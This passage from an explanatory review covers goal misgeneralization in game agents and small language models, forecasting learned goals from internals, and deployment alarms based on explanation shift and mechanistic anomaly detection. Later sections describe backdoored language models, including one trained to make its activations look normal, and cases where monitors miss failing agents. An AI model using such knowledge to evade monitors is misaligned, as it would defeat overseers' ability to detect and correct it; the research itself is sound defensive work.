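The researchers tested two practical methods. Robust prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret, trains the agent on them, and continues to sample new levels to see whether they belong in the store. ACCEL does the same but also makes altered copies of stored levels, for instance by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these alterations could produce more distinguishing levels from existing ones, but could not turn other levels into distinguishing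 ones.

With standard training, agents pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in two environments (cheese in the corner, and Keys and Chests) and about 1% in the dish environment. With cheese in the corner, every regret-based method worked at 1%. ACCEL with the exact regret was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. In the dish environment with very rare distinguishing levels, 1.5 billion steps of standard training achieved less than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

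However, the exact regret is rarely available. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that computing it requires the optimal policy, so practical methods rely on rough substitutes in complex environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated regret as the best score the agent had ever achieved on a level minus its current average. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests. An agent seldom gets a high score by luck when chests are scarce, so the estimated regret was probably too low in the levels that mattered.

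Even in the simple cheese maze, some agents trained this way still failed when the cheese was in particular positions. The adversary can amplify distinguishing levels only if the generator produces them or the adversary can create them by editing. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in these rare levels, where designers are least likely to have checked it.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without that reward in *CoinRun*. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins without receiving any reward. An algorithm, ACE, then produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end, and a single piece of human feedback showed which was intended. After further training with that reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from about 59% for the ordinary agent. ACE is proprietary, so the result is hard for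 others to examine.

None of these experiments measured explanations, so they are only indirect evidence about them. If training gives the mouse the intended goal, "it goes for the cheese" becomes a better forecast, but only because the mouse has changed. The saliency map or probe behind the forecast is no more informative than before. The forecast also improves only on the kinds of levels that training covered. If an adversary can move the coin but always builds a solid end wall, its levels would not show what the agent does when the wall is permeable.

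Regret-based training could still help researchers test explanations, because the adversary stores levels where the agent has gone wrong. Researchers could exclude some similar levels from training and use them to check their forecasts.

### Which policy does the score describe?

These comparisons all depend on scores, which can be misleading in ways that matter for explanations. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Abhisek Keshari tested the same trained agents both by sampling their actions and by always taking the most probable one, then compared the scores with those of random play on the same unseen levels.

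| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

Sampling actions works far better in Miner, but taking the most probable action works better in FruitBot, so no fixed correction can convert scores from one method into scores from the other.

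Random play scored 3.28 in Procgen's CoinRun, where a coin is worth 10 points, so it finished about a third of the levels. If it does as well in the original version of CoinRun, Hilton and colleagues' agents with 100 training levels were less than twice as successful as random play, completing 62% to 64% of unseen levels.

A random-play baseline also affects how to interpret the gap between scores on training and unseen levels. With longer training and a different configuration, Heist agents scored 6.94 on their training levels, where random play scored 3.54. On unseen levels they scored 3.00, about the same as random play, so they don't appear to generalize. Researchers should make this comparison before trying to explain how an agent generalizes.

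Keshari suggests that an agent taking its most probable action may repeat a failing move forever, while random play would eventually escape. Several of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing, which can split the probability of one move among them. Keshari tested whether this was the cause by combining the duplicates, but that did not help. Most of the agents had trained for only 8 million steps, compared with 200 million for Langosco and colleagues' agents, so many still spread their probabilities widely. In StarPilot, where the probabilities were most concentrated, the two ways of choosing actions gave similar scores.

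Researchers often rely on their software's default for whether to sample an agent's actions. Of 12 published Procgen codebases, 11 test agents on unseen levels, and all 11 sample actions when the agent outputs probabilities. In nine of those 11, the test code doesn't set this explicitly.

An explanation has to describe the same policy whose behaviour is scored. Suppose an agent stands against a low wall and assigns probabilities of 0.40 to moving right, 0.35 to jumping and 0.25 to moving left. If it always takes the most probable action, it pushes against the wall forever. If it samples, it will probably jump within a few steps. A saliency map for "right" covers every action in the first case but only 40% of them in the second. Similarly, a forecast that the agent will get stuck is correct in the first case but probably wrong in the second.

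Hilton and colleagues' agent sampled its actions, and they traced some of its rare failures partly to unlucky samples. An explanation of the agent's most probable action could not have accounted for those failures. For a policy that samples its actions, it is better to forecast probabilities, such as the chance that the agent reaches the coin, and to test those forecasts over many runs of the same level.

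## Can explanations taken in training forecast which goal an agent will pursue?

To forecast an agent's goal, researchers have to name it before seeing the agent on any shifted level. In much of the research on CoinRun, they moved the coin, saw the agent run past it, and only then looked for the reason. The cleanest attempts at forecasting use small language networks, because researchers can train hundreds of them and check whether something inside each network predicts its later behaviour.

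### Two rules that agree in training

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit every training string. The counting rule accepts a string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to come after the opening bracket it matches. For example, "(())" satisfies both rules and "((()" satisfies neither. The shifted strings, such as "))((", satisfy only the counting rule, so they separate the two rules as distinguishing levels in a game separate two goals.

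The models varied in depth, number of attention heads, random seed and weight decay (a penalty that keeps parameters small). All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the shifted strings, 66 models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%, as the nesting rule requires. Many of the others mixed the two.

Another 18 single-layer models trained without weight decay accepted a shifted string if its first symbol was an opening bracket. That rule gets half of the unacceptable training strings wrong, so these models can't have been relying on it in training. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training and that the finished network overrode it only on familiar strings. If so, the problem is worse than having several goals that fit the training record, because even a complete list of the rules that fit would have omitted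 the one the models used after the shift.

To forecast which rule a model would follow, the researchers looked for signs that it kept track of nesting. Let

d(j) = opening brackets − closing brackets among the first j symbols

A string is properly nested if d never falls below zero and ends at zero. In "())(", d takes the values 1, 0, −1 and 0, so the third symbol is a violation. A model that only counts needs the final value of d, but a model that checks nesting must also register whether d was ever negative. Many unacceptable training strings contain violations, so the researchers could look for signs that the model registers them without using shifted strings.

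They measured how much weight each attention head gave to each symbol when the model made its decision. They counted a head as tracking violations if its weights separated violations from other symbols in at least 80% of the strings that had both. They predicted that a model with at least one such head would follow the nesting rule.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a tracking head rejected more than half of the shifted strings. But 32% of the models that rejected more than half had no tracking head, so the forecast missed them.

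Li and colleagues also compared this forecast with two others by AUC, which here measures how well a forecast ranks nesting models above the rest. One of the two used five simple statistics of attention on familiar strings. The other used only the network's depth, width and weight decay.

| Basis of the forecast | AUC for new models with familiar training settings | AUC for new models with unfamiliar training settings |
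|---|---|---|
| Presence of a tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the first column, forecasts from training settings were better than forecasts from the network's internals. A developer who has already trained many similar models and tested them after the shift may learn more from those tests than from the new model's activations. But when the combination of depth and weight decay was unfamiliar, the forecast from training settings was close to guessing, while the internal signs kept much of their predictive value. The tracking-head forecast also didn't need to be fitted to results from after the shift, unlike the other two.

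In a second experiment, Li and colleagues removed the differences in training settings by analysing 79 language models that differed essentially only in random seed. The models turned statements into questions. Given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a model had to produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

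This time the sign was an attention head in the first three layers that gave the main auxiliary more than 0.2 of its attention in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% went on to favour the main-clause rule, and 85% of all the models that favoured the rule had such a head.

These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models favoured the main-clause rule, so forecasting that rule for every model would have been right 67% of the time. The head-based forecast was right for about 57 models, or 72%, so its predictive validity against that baseline is only about 0.05. The AUC of 0.76 shows that the sign carries information, but it adds little to a yes-or-no forecast when most models learn the same rule.

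### Good signs can be poor causes

Li and colleagues tested whether a tracking head forecasts nesting because the model uses it to check nesting. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly, which erases any tracking. The results were hard to reconcile with a simple causal explanation.

The researchers found two main types of tracking head. A violation-detecting head always gives more weight to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the string ends with d below zero, and otherwise gives more weight to the other symbols. Sign-matching heads were much more common. When the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on shifted strings, both types were associated with nesting. But erasing the attention patterns made models with violation-detecting heads follow the nesting rule less and models with sign-matching heads follow it more. So the sign-matching pattern was evidence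 that a model had learned nesting, even though the pattern interfered with the model's use of the rule.

This result is somewhat narrow because it depends on how the heads were classified. When the researchers instead classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as a forecaster would have to, erasing either type tended to reduce nesting. The two classifications differ partly because heads can change their behaviour after the shift. All the shifted strings end with d at zero, so a sign-matching head should favour the symbols that are not violations. Yet 25% of the heads classified as sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the shifted ones. A correct description of such a head in training would have been wrong after the shift, even when the forecast about the whole model was right.

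Causal tests on familiar strings were also a poor guide to how much the attention heads mattered on shifted ones. Erasing the heads' attention patterns reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average on familiar strings, but had substantial effects on shifted strings. The two effects correlated at only 0.24 across models. One possible reason is that the networks contain backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings and fail on unfamiliar ones.

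In the question-forming models, erasing the relevant heads had almost no effect before or after the shift. Li and colleagues compare such predictive signs to correlations in genetics. Red hair, for instance, can help predict a person's response to painkillers even though hair colour doesn't affect how the drug works. However, a correlation found in one population may not hold in another, and the fall in AUC from 0.85 to 0.73 for unfamiliar training settings may be an example.

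### Checking the mechanism on each new input

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that after a shift, internal features with a causal role were better predictors than features without one. This seems to support the opposite conclusion. They worked mainly with one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to predict whether each of its answers was correct.

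In one of the five tasks Huang and colleagues studied, the model has to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to" with the right name, here Anna. Earlier research had found that models do this partly by computing a position variable, which records whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues located the part of the activations that carries this variable by swapping activations between sentences until the answers changed as they would if the variable itself had been swapped.

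Their method of counterfactual simulation then tests each new sentence as follows:

1. Run the model on the new sentence and record the activations that carry the position variable.
2. Insert them into the model while it processes other sentences that it is known to answer correctly, such as one about Carla and David.
3. Check whether the model now gives the name in the recorded position, which would be Carla if the recorded position is "first".
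4. Repeat this with several sentences and average the results.

If v is the recorded value and bᵢ is everything else in the activations for the i-th familiar sentence, the score is roughly

score = (1/k) Σ P(expected answer | v, bᵢ)

where k is the number of sentences. A high score means that the variable still determines the answer whatever surrounds it, so the method predicts that the model's answer to the new sentence is correct.

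Value probing requires fewer resources. It fits a classifier to the same activations to tell "first" from "second", and uses the classifier's confidence as the prediction. Unlike an ordinary correctness probe, which learns directly from examples of right and wrong answers, it needs no wrong answers for training. However, it will give low confidence if an unfamiliar input produces activations between the two classes or far from both.

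The table compares the methods on the name task and on a second task, where the model judges whether a price lies within a range. After the shift, the names were in another language or the prices were in a different currency format. All figures are AUCs for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Method | Names: familiar | Names: new language | Prices: familiar | Prices: new currency format |
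|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence in its first words | 0.935 | 0.767 | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Correctness probe at the end of the prompt | 0.822 | 0.607 | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Correctness probe on the causal variable | 0.914 | 0.806 | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Value probing | 0.804 | 0.611 | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.856 |

On familiar prices, the two correctness probes tied for first place, but both fell to around 0.65 on the new currency format. Counterfactual simulation fell much less. It did best on eight of the ten shifts, and its average AUC across them was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Value probing was only occasionally competitive.

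These results depend on knowing what the model should compute and how to read its answer. For the new currency format, counterfactual simulation scored 0.856 when the researchers compared the meaning of the answers, but 0.624 when they compared only the first words. On familiar questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to algebra, the model's own confidence scored slightly higher than counterfactual simulation (0.810 against 0.785). For MMLU, the researchers knew only part of the mechanism, mainly how the model handles multiple-choice options.

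The two papers mostly don't conflict, because they forecast different things. Li and colleagues compare many models and ask which rule each one has learned. A side effect of learning a rule can identify the models that learned it, even if none of them uses the side effect. Huang and colleagues test one model on many inputs and ask whether a known computation worked on each. A side effect is much less useful for that, because it can appear even when the computation fails.

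Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour, but the question-forming models look like a counterexample. Even a feature the model uses may be a poor signal. Huang and colleagues found early-layer features that had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily even when its final answer is wrong.

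Counterfactual simulation runs on the shifted input itself, so someone assessing a new agent can use it to judge an answer without knowing the correct one, but not to forecast behaviour from training data alone. Li and colleagues' method does make such forecasts, but it predicts which rule a model will follow only because they already knew what to look for.

### Cheese or corner

The most closely studied agent with two competing goals is the maze-solving agent that Langosco and colleagues trained. Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and others analysed it in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They tested it in mazes where the cheese was away from its usual place near the top right corner, and where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square.

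The explanation "it goes for the cheese" was right in the 71.4% of these mazes where the agent reached the cheese. The baseline, "it goes to the same place as in training", could have been right in at most 28.6%, which gives the cheese explanation a predictive validity of at least 0.43. Neither explanation accounts for an agent that pursues the cheese in some mazes and ignores it in others.

Three distances helped to predict whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. A simple statistical model using these distances was right 82.4% of the time in mazes it had not seen. However, the model was fitted to thousands of other shifted mazes, so this result shows that the agent's choice is predictable but doesn't show that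 anyone could have predicted it from training.

An earlier post, also called *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, used four distances in an analysis that indicated the agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the fork was farther from the corner, the opposite of what the researchers expected. In a follow-up, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner concluded that this effect was a statistical artefact. The distances are strongly correlated, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. Of three predictors, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner was the best on its own, with an accuracy of 77.3%.

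The researchers made some forecasts in advance. Before the project, Turner proposed testing whether straight-line distance to the cheese affected the agent's decisions, as well as the number of steps. For a time-discounting agent with fixed goals, only the number of steps should matter, because it determines how long the reward takes to arrive. An effect of straight-line distance appeared, but Peli and Alex call the evidence weak, and the effect vanished in a second batch of 10,000 runs.

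In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner (username TurnTrout) invited readers to make forecasts before the team published its results. Readers knew the agent's architecture and training, and that it was a known case of goal misgeneralization, but they had not examined its activations. One reader, who had already talked to the team, expected the agent to go to the top right unless the cheese was within about five squares. The reader was right about the two competing goals and the importance of distance, but the effect of distance was smooth, with no clear cut-off, and the reader's rule left out how close the cheese was to the corner.

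### What editing the maze agent showed

Unlike the behavioural statistics, the internal analysis tested how the 11 channels that track the cheese affect the agent's route. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect the route mainly through the cheese's location, though other information also has some influence.

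Changing one of the 32,768 activations in that layer could make the agent head for a chosen part of the maze. This worked best for targets near its usual path to the top right. In 13-by-13 mazes, the agent's average probability per step of going straight to the target was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese at the target worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

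The researchers also subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese, and the agent then mostly ignored the cheese. Adding the difference had no effect. In a similar edit for the corner, adding the difference made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to.

One reader objected that the channels might record only where the agent believes the cheese is, not a motivation to seek it. Some of the evidence supports this. The subtraction also worked in other mazes if the cheese was in the same place or nearby, but usually not otherwise, as one would expect if the subtraction hid the cheese from the rest of the network. Turner replied that changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location counts as redirecting its motivation.

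Finding a channel that accurately tracks the cheese is not enough to forecast whether the agent will choose the cheese over the corner. The researchers predicted that choice from distances measured in the maze, without using the channels. They also identified the channels by moving the cheese. In training mazes, the cheese and the corner were always close together, so it would have been harder to tell a cheese channel from one that marks the top right.

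### Policies that people can read

Another approach is to train a policy whose rules people can read directly, rather than infer from a large network. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) does this with SYMPOL, a method that trains decision trees with about 50 nodes on average. Each branching point compares one number from the observation with a threshold, and each path ends in an action.

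Other methods often train a neural network first and then fit a tree to its behaviour. The tree can differ from the network, as any simplified copy can differ from its original. SYMPOL trains the tree itself by reinforcement learning, so the tree people read is the actual policy. The critic can still be an ordinary neural network.

Marton and colleagues trained such an agent in DistShift, a small grid in which it has to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and kept the layout fixed during training. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis that retells the case, reports that the tree immediately showed that the agent's rules were a shortcut that worked only for the training layout, and that it had not learned the actual task. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. The researchers then retrained it with randomized positions.

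The thesis presents this as goal misgeneralization, but an agent that gets stuck is no longer acting competently. The tree usefully showed that the agent would fail, but it did not identify a proxy goal that the agent would competently pursue.

A decision tree can in principle support much stronger forecasts than a saliency map or a probe, because it specifies an action for every possible observation. If no branch depends on the goal's position, moving the goal cannot affect the agent's choice until something else in its observation changes. But a person still has to work out how a tree with 50 nodes will behave over many steps. The approach also needs observations in which each number is meaningful by itself, which is seldom true of the pixels in a game screen.

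In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) convert game screens into named concepts before the agent uses them. The agent receives a list of objects with properties such as position, and fixed formulas use these to calculate relations such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose actions from these concepts, which form a "bottleneck" because the agent receives no other information. The researchers then convert the network into a decision tree.

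In Pong, the opponent's paddle always follows the ball, so a player can position its own paddle by watching the opponent's. Delfosse and colleagues discovered this shortcut by inspecting the concept-based agent, and they found it in ordinary agents too. They describe the problem as previously unknown, although Pong is one of the most familiar games in the field. An ordinary agent scored well and its importance maps looked sensible, but it could not catch the ball when the researchers made the opponent invisible.

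The remedy was to delete the relation between the two paddles from the list of concepts and retrain the agent. This is easy when the unwanted concept has a name. The agent can't use a concept that is missing from the list, but it can combine the listed concepts in unexpected ways, and a large tree could make such combinations hard to spot. In these experiments, a separate tool supplied the object descriptions, so the agents did not have to learn to recognize objects.

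### What the analysts knew beforehand

These successes differ in how much the analysts already knew about the failure.

| Study | What the analysts knew beforehand | What they based their prediction on |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The two rules that fit the training data | Attention on familiar strings |
| Huang and colleagues | The computation that leads to a correct answer | Activations on each shifted input |
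| *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* | That the agent sometimes ignored the cheese | Distances in shifted mazes |
| Marton and colleagues | That the training layout never varied, in an environment meant for testing shifts | The decision tree |
| Delfosse and colleagues | No known fault in Pong agents | The agent's concepts and decision rules |

Only the Pong case seems to have uncovered an unsuspected shortcut, and even there the researchers had supplied the concept that revealed it. Li and colleagues come closest to a forecast, but they designed the data to separate two rules and then looked for heads suited to one of them. Choosing between two known rules is much easier than noticing that a model might judge a string by its first bracket.

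None of these studies forecast the goals of many game-playing agents without knowing how they would behave after the shift. Langosco and colleagues' study is a partial exception because it covers 15 maze agents, each trained with the cheese in a region of a different size. The effects of distance were mostly consistent across these agents, but the researchers measured those effects on shifted mazes.

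### A blind test

The small maze agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained would suit a blind test because, in one batch of 100, about half preferred a red line and about half a green one. Always forecasting the same colour would be right about half the time, so forecasts based on explanations would have plenty of room to do better.

One team would train a new batch of agents and test their preferences but keep the results secret. A second team would receive the agents' parameters and the training levels and write down a probability for each preference. Some forecasters could use attributions and others could use probes. They could first try measuring how strongly each agent's choices depend on the red and green parts of the image.

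With 100 agents, chance alone would often move the score about 5 percentage points either way, so a method would need to be right for around 60 agents to be clearly better than guessing. The researchers should also include agents with a different architecture or training method, because Li and colleagues' results were worse in unfamiliar settings.

The experiment would also test whether explanations can reveal an unsuspected goal. Half the forecasters would know that the choice was between red and green. The others would know only that the agents had learned to reach a yellow line, and would have to come up with other goals the agents might pursue.

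## Can a change in explanations give warning during deployment?

To forecast an agent's goal before deployment, researchers have generally needed to know which goals to look for. An alarm that runs during deployment might work without anyone predicting what could go wrong, because it could compare the agent's explanations with those from training and alert someone when they differ.

The basic procedure has four steps:

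1. Run the agent in trusted episodes, where people have checked its behaviour, and store an explanation of each step, such as a list of attribution scores.
2. Compute the same kind of explanation in new episodes.
3. Train a classifier on part of both sets to tell the old explanations from the new ones.
4. Test the classifier on the rest. If its AUC is close to 0.5, it can't tell the two sets apart and the alarm stays silent. A clearly higher AUC sets off the alarm.

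### Explanation shift

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, developed this procedure for models that predict from tables of data, not for agents. They explained each prediction with Shapley values, which add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. So if the predictions change, the Shapley values must change too.

Attributions can also reveal a change that is hard to see in the inputs. In one experiment, a model learned to predict the product of two unrelated features. In the new data, the features had a correlation of 0.2, but each feature's own distribution was unchanged. A standard statistical test found no significant difference in either feature (p = 0.33 and p = 0.60) but strong evidence of a difference in the attributions (p below 10⁻¹⁴⁷).

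In another test, the researchers shifted a feature that was irrelevant to the correct answer. This changed the inputs but not the attributions or predictions. A monitor on the inputs would have raised a false alarm, and avoiding such alarms is the main advantage of monitoring explanations instead.

However, attributions can change while every prediction stays correct. Suppose a model adds two features, the first ranging from 0 to 1 in training and the second from 1 to 2. Each feature's Shapley value is its value minus its training average, so in training both Shapley values are between −0.5 and 0.5. If the features then swap ranges, the first feature's Shapley values range from 0.5 to 1.5 and the second's from −1.5 to −0.5. A classifier could separate the old and new attributions perfectly. Yet the predictions have the same distribution as before, and if the sum is still the right answer,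 the model makes no mistakes.

Mougan and colleagues also trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. They applied the model to 2018 data and trained a separate detector for each state. The detectors found the smallest change in California and the largest in Puerto Rico, where the attribution to citizenship status had changed most. This shows where the model's attributions had changed, but not whether its predictions had become worse.

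Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that, without correct answers for the new data, their method cannot predict a loss of performance or detect a change in the relation between inputs and answers. If a new railway halved everyone's commute, for example, the model could receive the same inputs and produce the same attributions while its predictions became wrong. They also leave open whether the method would work on images or text.

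### Attributions that stay the same while performance falls

Amazon SageMaker and Google Vertex AI already offer monitoring that treats changing attributions as a possible sign of worse performance, according to *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024). The paper adds that nobody has established when this sign is reliable.

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested the idea on models built from many decision trees. They added noise to the inputs, then checked whether the features with the largest average Shapley values and their order stayed the same. On an artificial dataset, one model's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.85, but its top five features and their order did not change.

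In a more troubling case, adding noise to age and race in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, raised the share of people in the protected group whom the model wrongly flagged from 38% to 70%. Age was not among the top five features before or after the change, so someone monitoring that list would have had no reason to suspect age.

Zafar and colleagues therefore combined Shapley values with other monitors, including one that looks for changes in the inputs and one that fits a simple decision tree to the model's predictions. The combined system raised an alert in all 22 of the tests they list, including one in which the model's AUC had not changed. The alerts were correct in that the data had changed every time, but a system that always raises an alert cannot distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false alarms and suggest further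 tests on harmless cases.

### The agent that ignores the coin raises no alarm

An alarm based on changed explanations can give exactly the wrong result for an agent with a proxy goal. In the ten-cell corridor from earlier, the agent starts in cell 5 and the coin is always in cell 10 during training. One agent seeks the coin and another always moves right. Let each agent's output be +1 if it prefers to move right and −1 if it prefers to move left. Both agents output +1 throughout training, so their average output is +1 and the coin's Shapley value is zero.

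Now the coin is in cell 3. The agent that always moves right still outputs +1, so its Shapley values sum to 1 − 1 = 0. The coin's value remains zero because the coin doesn't affect this agent's output. The coin-seeking agent outputs −1, so its values sum to −1 − 1 = −2, and the coin accounts for the entire −2.

An alarm triggered by any change in the coin's value would therefore go off for the agent that goes to the coin but not for the agent that runs away from it. If the coin is equally likely to be in any of the nine cells other than cell 5, the coin-seeking agent sets off a false alarm in four of the nine levels. The other agent fails in those same four levels and never sets off the alarm.

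This calculation keeps the training average as its reference because a new reference could by itself change the scores, as with the vehicle and its road signs.

The coin's vanished contribution in CoinRun may look like a counterexample, but its cause is unknown and it concerned the critic, not the actor.

An explanation can change or stay the same whether or not the agent fails, so there are four combinations. The table gives an example of each for an agent and a matching case from Zafar and colleagues' prediction models.

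| Explanation | Goal or performance | Alarm | Agent | Prediction model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Failed | Correct | A mouse's saliency map moves from the cheese to the empty corner, and the mouse goes there | AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.81, and only one of the top three features remained in the top three |
| Changed | Held | False | The coin-seeking agent turns left towards a moved coin | AUC stayed at 0.87, but two of the top three features changed places |
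| Unchanged | Failed | Missed | The other agent moves right, away from the coin | AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.85, with the same top five features in the same order |
| Unchanged | Held | Correctly silent | Either agent moves right towards a coin in cell 8 | AUC stayed at 0.71, with the same top ten features in the same order |

### Testing whether the usual reason still applies

A more ambitious kind of alarm looks for behaviour that happens for an unusual reason. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research organization, and ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what an AI system knows.)

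The proposal uses the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. In the trusted data, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. A thief could later take the diamond and tamper with the cameras so that the picture stays the same. The model might correctly predict that picture, but for a different reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection would first find what explains the prediction on trusted data, then flag any new input where that explanation no longer accounts for the prediction.

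This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because a model may process a strange input normally or an ordinary-looking one abnormally. In principle, the alarm could therefore ignore harmless changes in the surroundings. But ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation for this purpose. It is also unclear how different a reason must be to count as new. For example, if the owner installs a second door and the diamond stays safe partly because of it, the usual explanation is incomplete even though nothing is wrong.

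ARC suggested testing the idea on backdoors, which are behaviours that someone plants in a model to appear only in response to a trigger. The experimenter then knows which inputs should produce a warning.

### Models that answer like Alice or Bob

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. They trained detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions with new names of both types.

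One of the simplest detectors measures how far the model's activations are from their usual values:

D(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here h is the list of activations for the new question, μ is their average on trusted questions, and Σ describes how they normally vary together. A deviation counts for more in directions where the activations normally vary little.

Results depended heavily on the task and the model. The table shows some of the AUCs for two language models of similar size.

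| Task | Mistral: average detector | Mistral: best detector | Llama: average detector | Llama: best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

For arithmetic, at least one detector was perfect on both models, but for sentiment the average detector did no better than guessing. The population questions also had an unintended shift in which of the answers were correct. Mistral's detectors still worked despite this shift, but Llama's did not. The "best" columns are optimistic, because anyone deploying a detector would have to choose it before seeing which one worked.

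Johnston and colleagues also built detectors that estimate how much each attention head affects the answer. These come closer to detecting the reason behind an answer. With the distance measure above, they did only slightly better than raw activations on Mistral (average AUC of 0.827 against 0.816) and worse on Llama (0.639 against 0.741). EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, from the same research group, reports that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat methods that use only activations.

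An earlier version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob. With more names, detection became harder on most tasks, often much harder. The detectors had apparently been responding partly to the unfamiliar name rather than the faulty reasoning. Similarly, an alarm for game agents could respond to a new background and still appear to work well if every test level with a moved coin also had a new background.

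One result on Mistral is more encouraging for early warning. The distance detector worked about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer (AUC 0.828) as when they would give different ones (0.790), so it could pick out a Bob-like case before the faulty rule produced a different answer. Some of this ability may still come from detecting the type of name, since a model must detect that type to select a rule.

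### Detecting a planted mechanism

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) got much better results by measuring whether a new input depends on the same parameters as trusted inputs. They made many slightly altered copies of a network and recorded how well each copy reproduced the original's answers. If the network recognizes aeroplanes by their wings, a change that harms its wing detection should harm its answers on all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes. If a planted trigger makes it label another picture an aeroplane, that answer should depend on different parameters.

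In its simplest form, the score for a new input x is

score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of corr[ℓ(z, w), ℓ(x, w)]

where w stands for the parameters of an altered copy, ℓ is the copy's error, and the correlation runs over all the copies. For the new input, the error is measured against the original network's own answer, so nobody needs to know the correct one. A low score sets off the alarm.

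On image networks with backdoors, the best version of the method that judges inputs one at a time had an average defence rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. The rating rewards blocking attacks and penalizes lost accuracy on normal images. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and the maximum is 1. The researchers set each alarm's threshold to give the best rating, which would be impossible without examples of the attack. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the rating fell to 0.63, against 0.59 for the best alternative. Part of the fall may be because a trigger that is rare in training works less often, leaving fewer successful attacks to block.

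On language models, the method had an AUC of at least 0.98 for every backdoor. One model gave a hostile reply whenever a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The method detected these cases with an AUC of 0.982, while the best of four activation-based detectors reached 0.761. It also had an AUC of 1.000 on a model trained to make its activations look normal.

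These detection rates are impressive, but a backdoor is an unusually favourable case because it adds a second mechanism that the trusted data never activate. The agent in the corridor has only one mechanism, "move right", and uses it in every trusted episode. After the coin moves, its actions should still depend on the same parameters, so its score should stay high.

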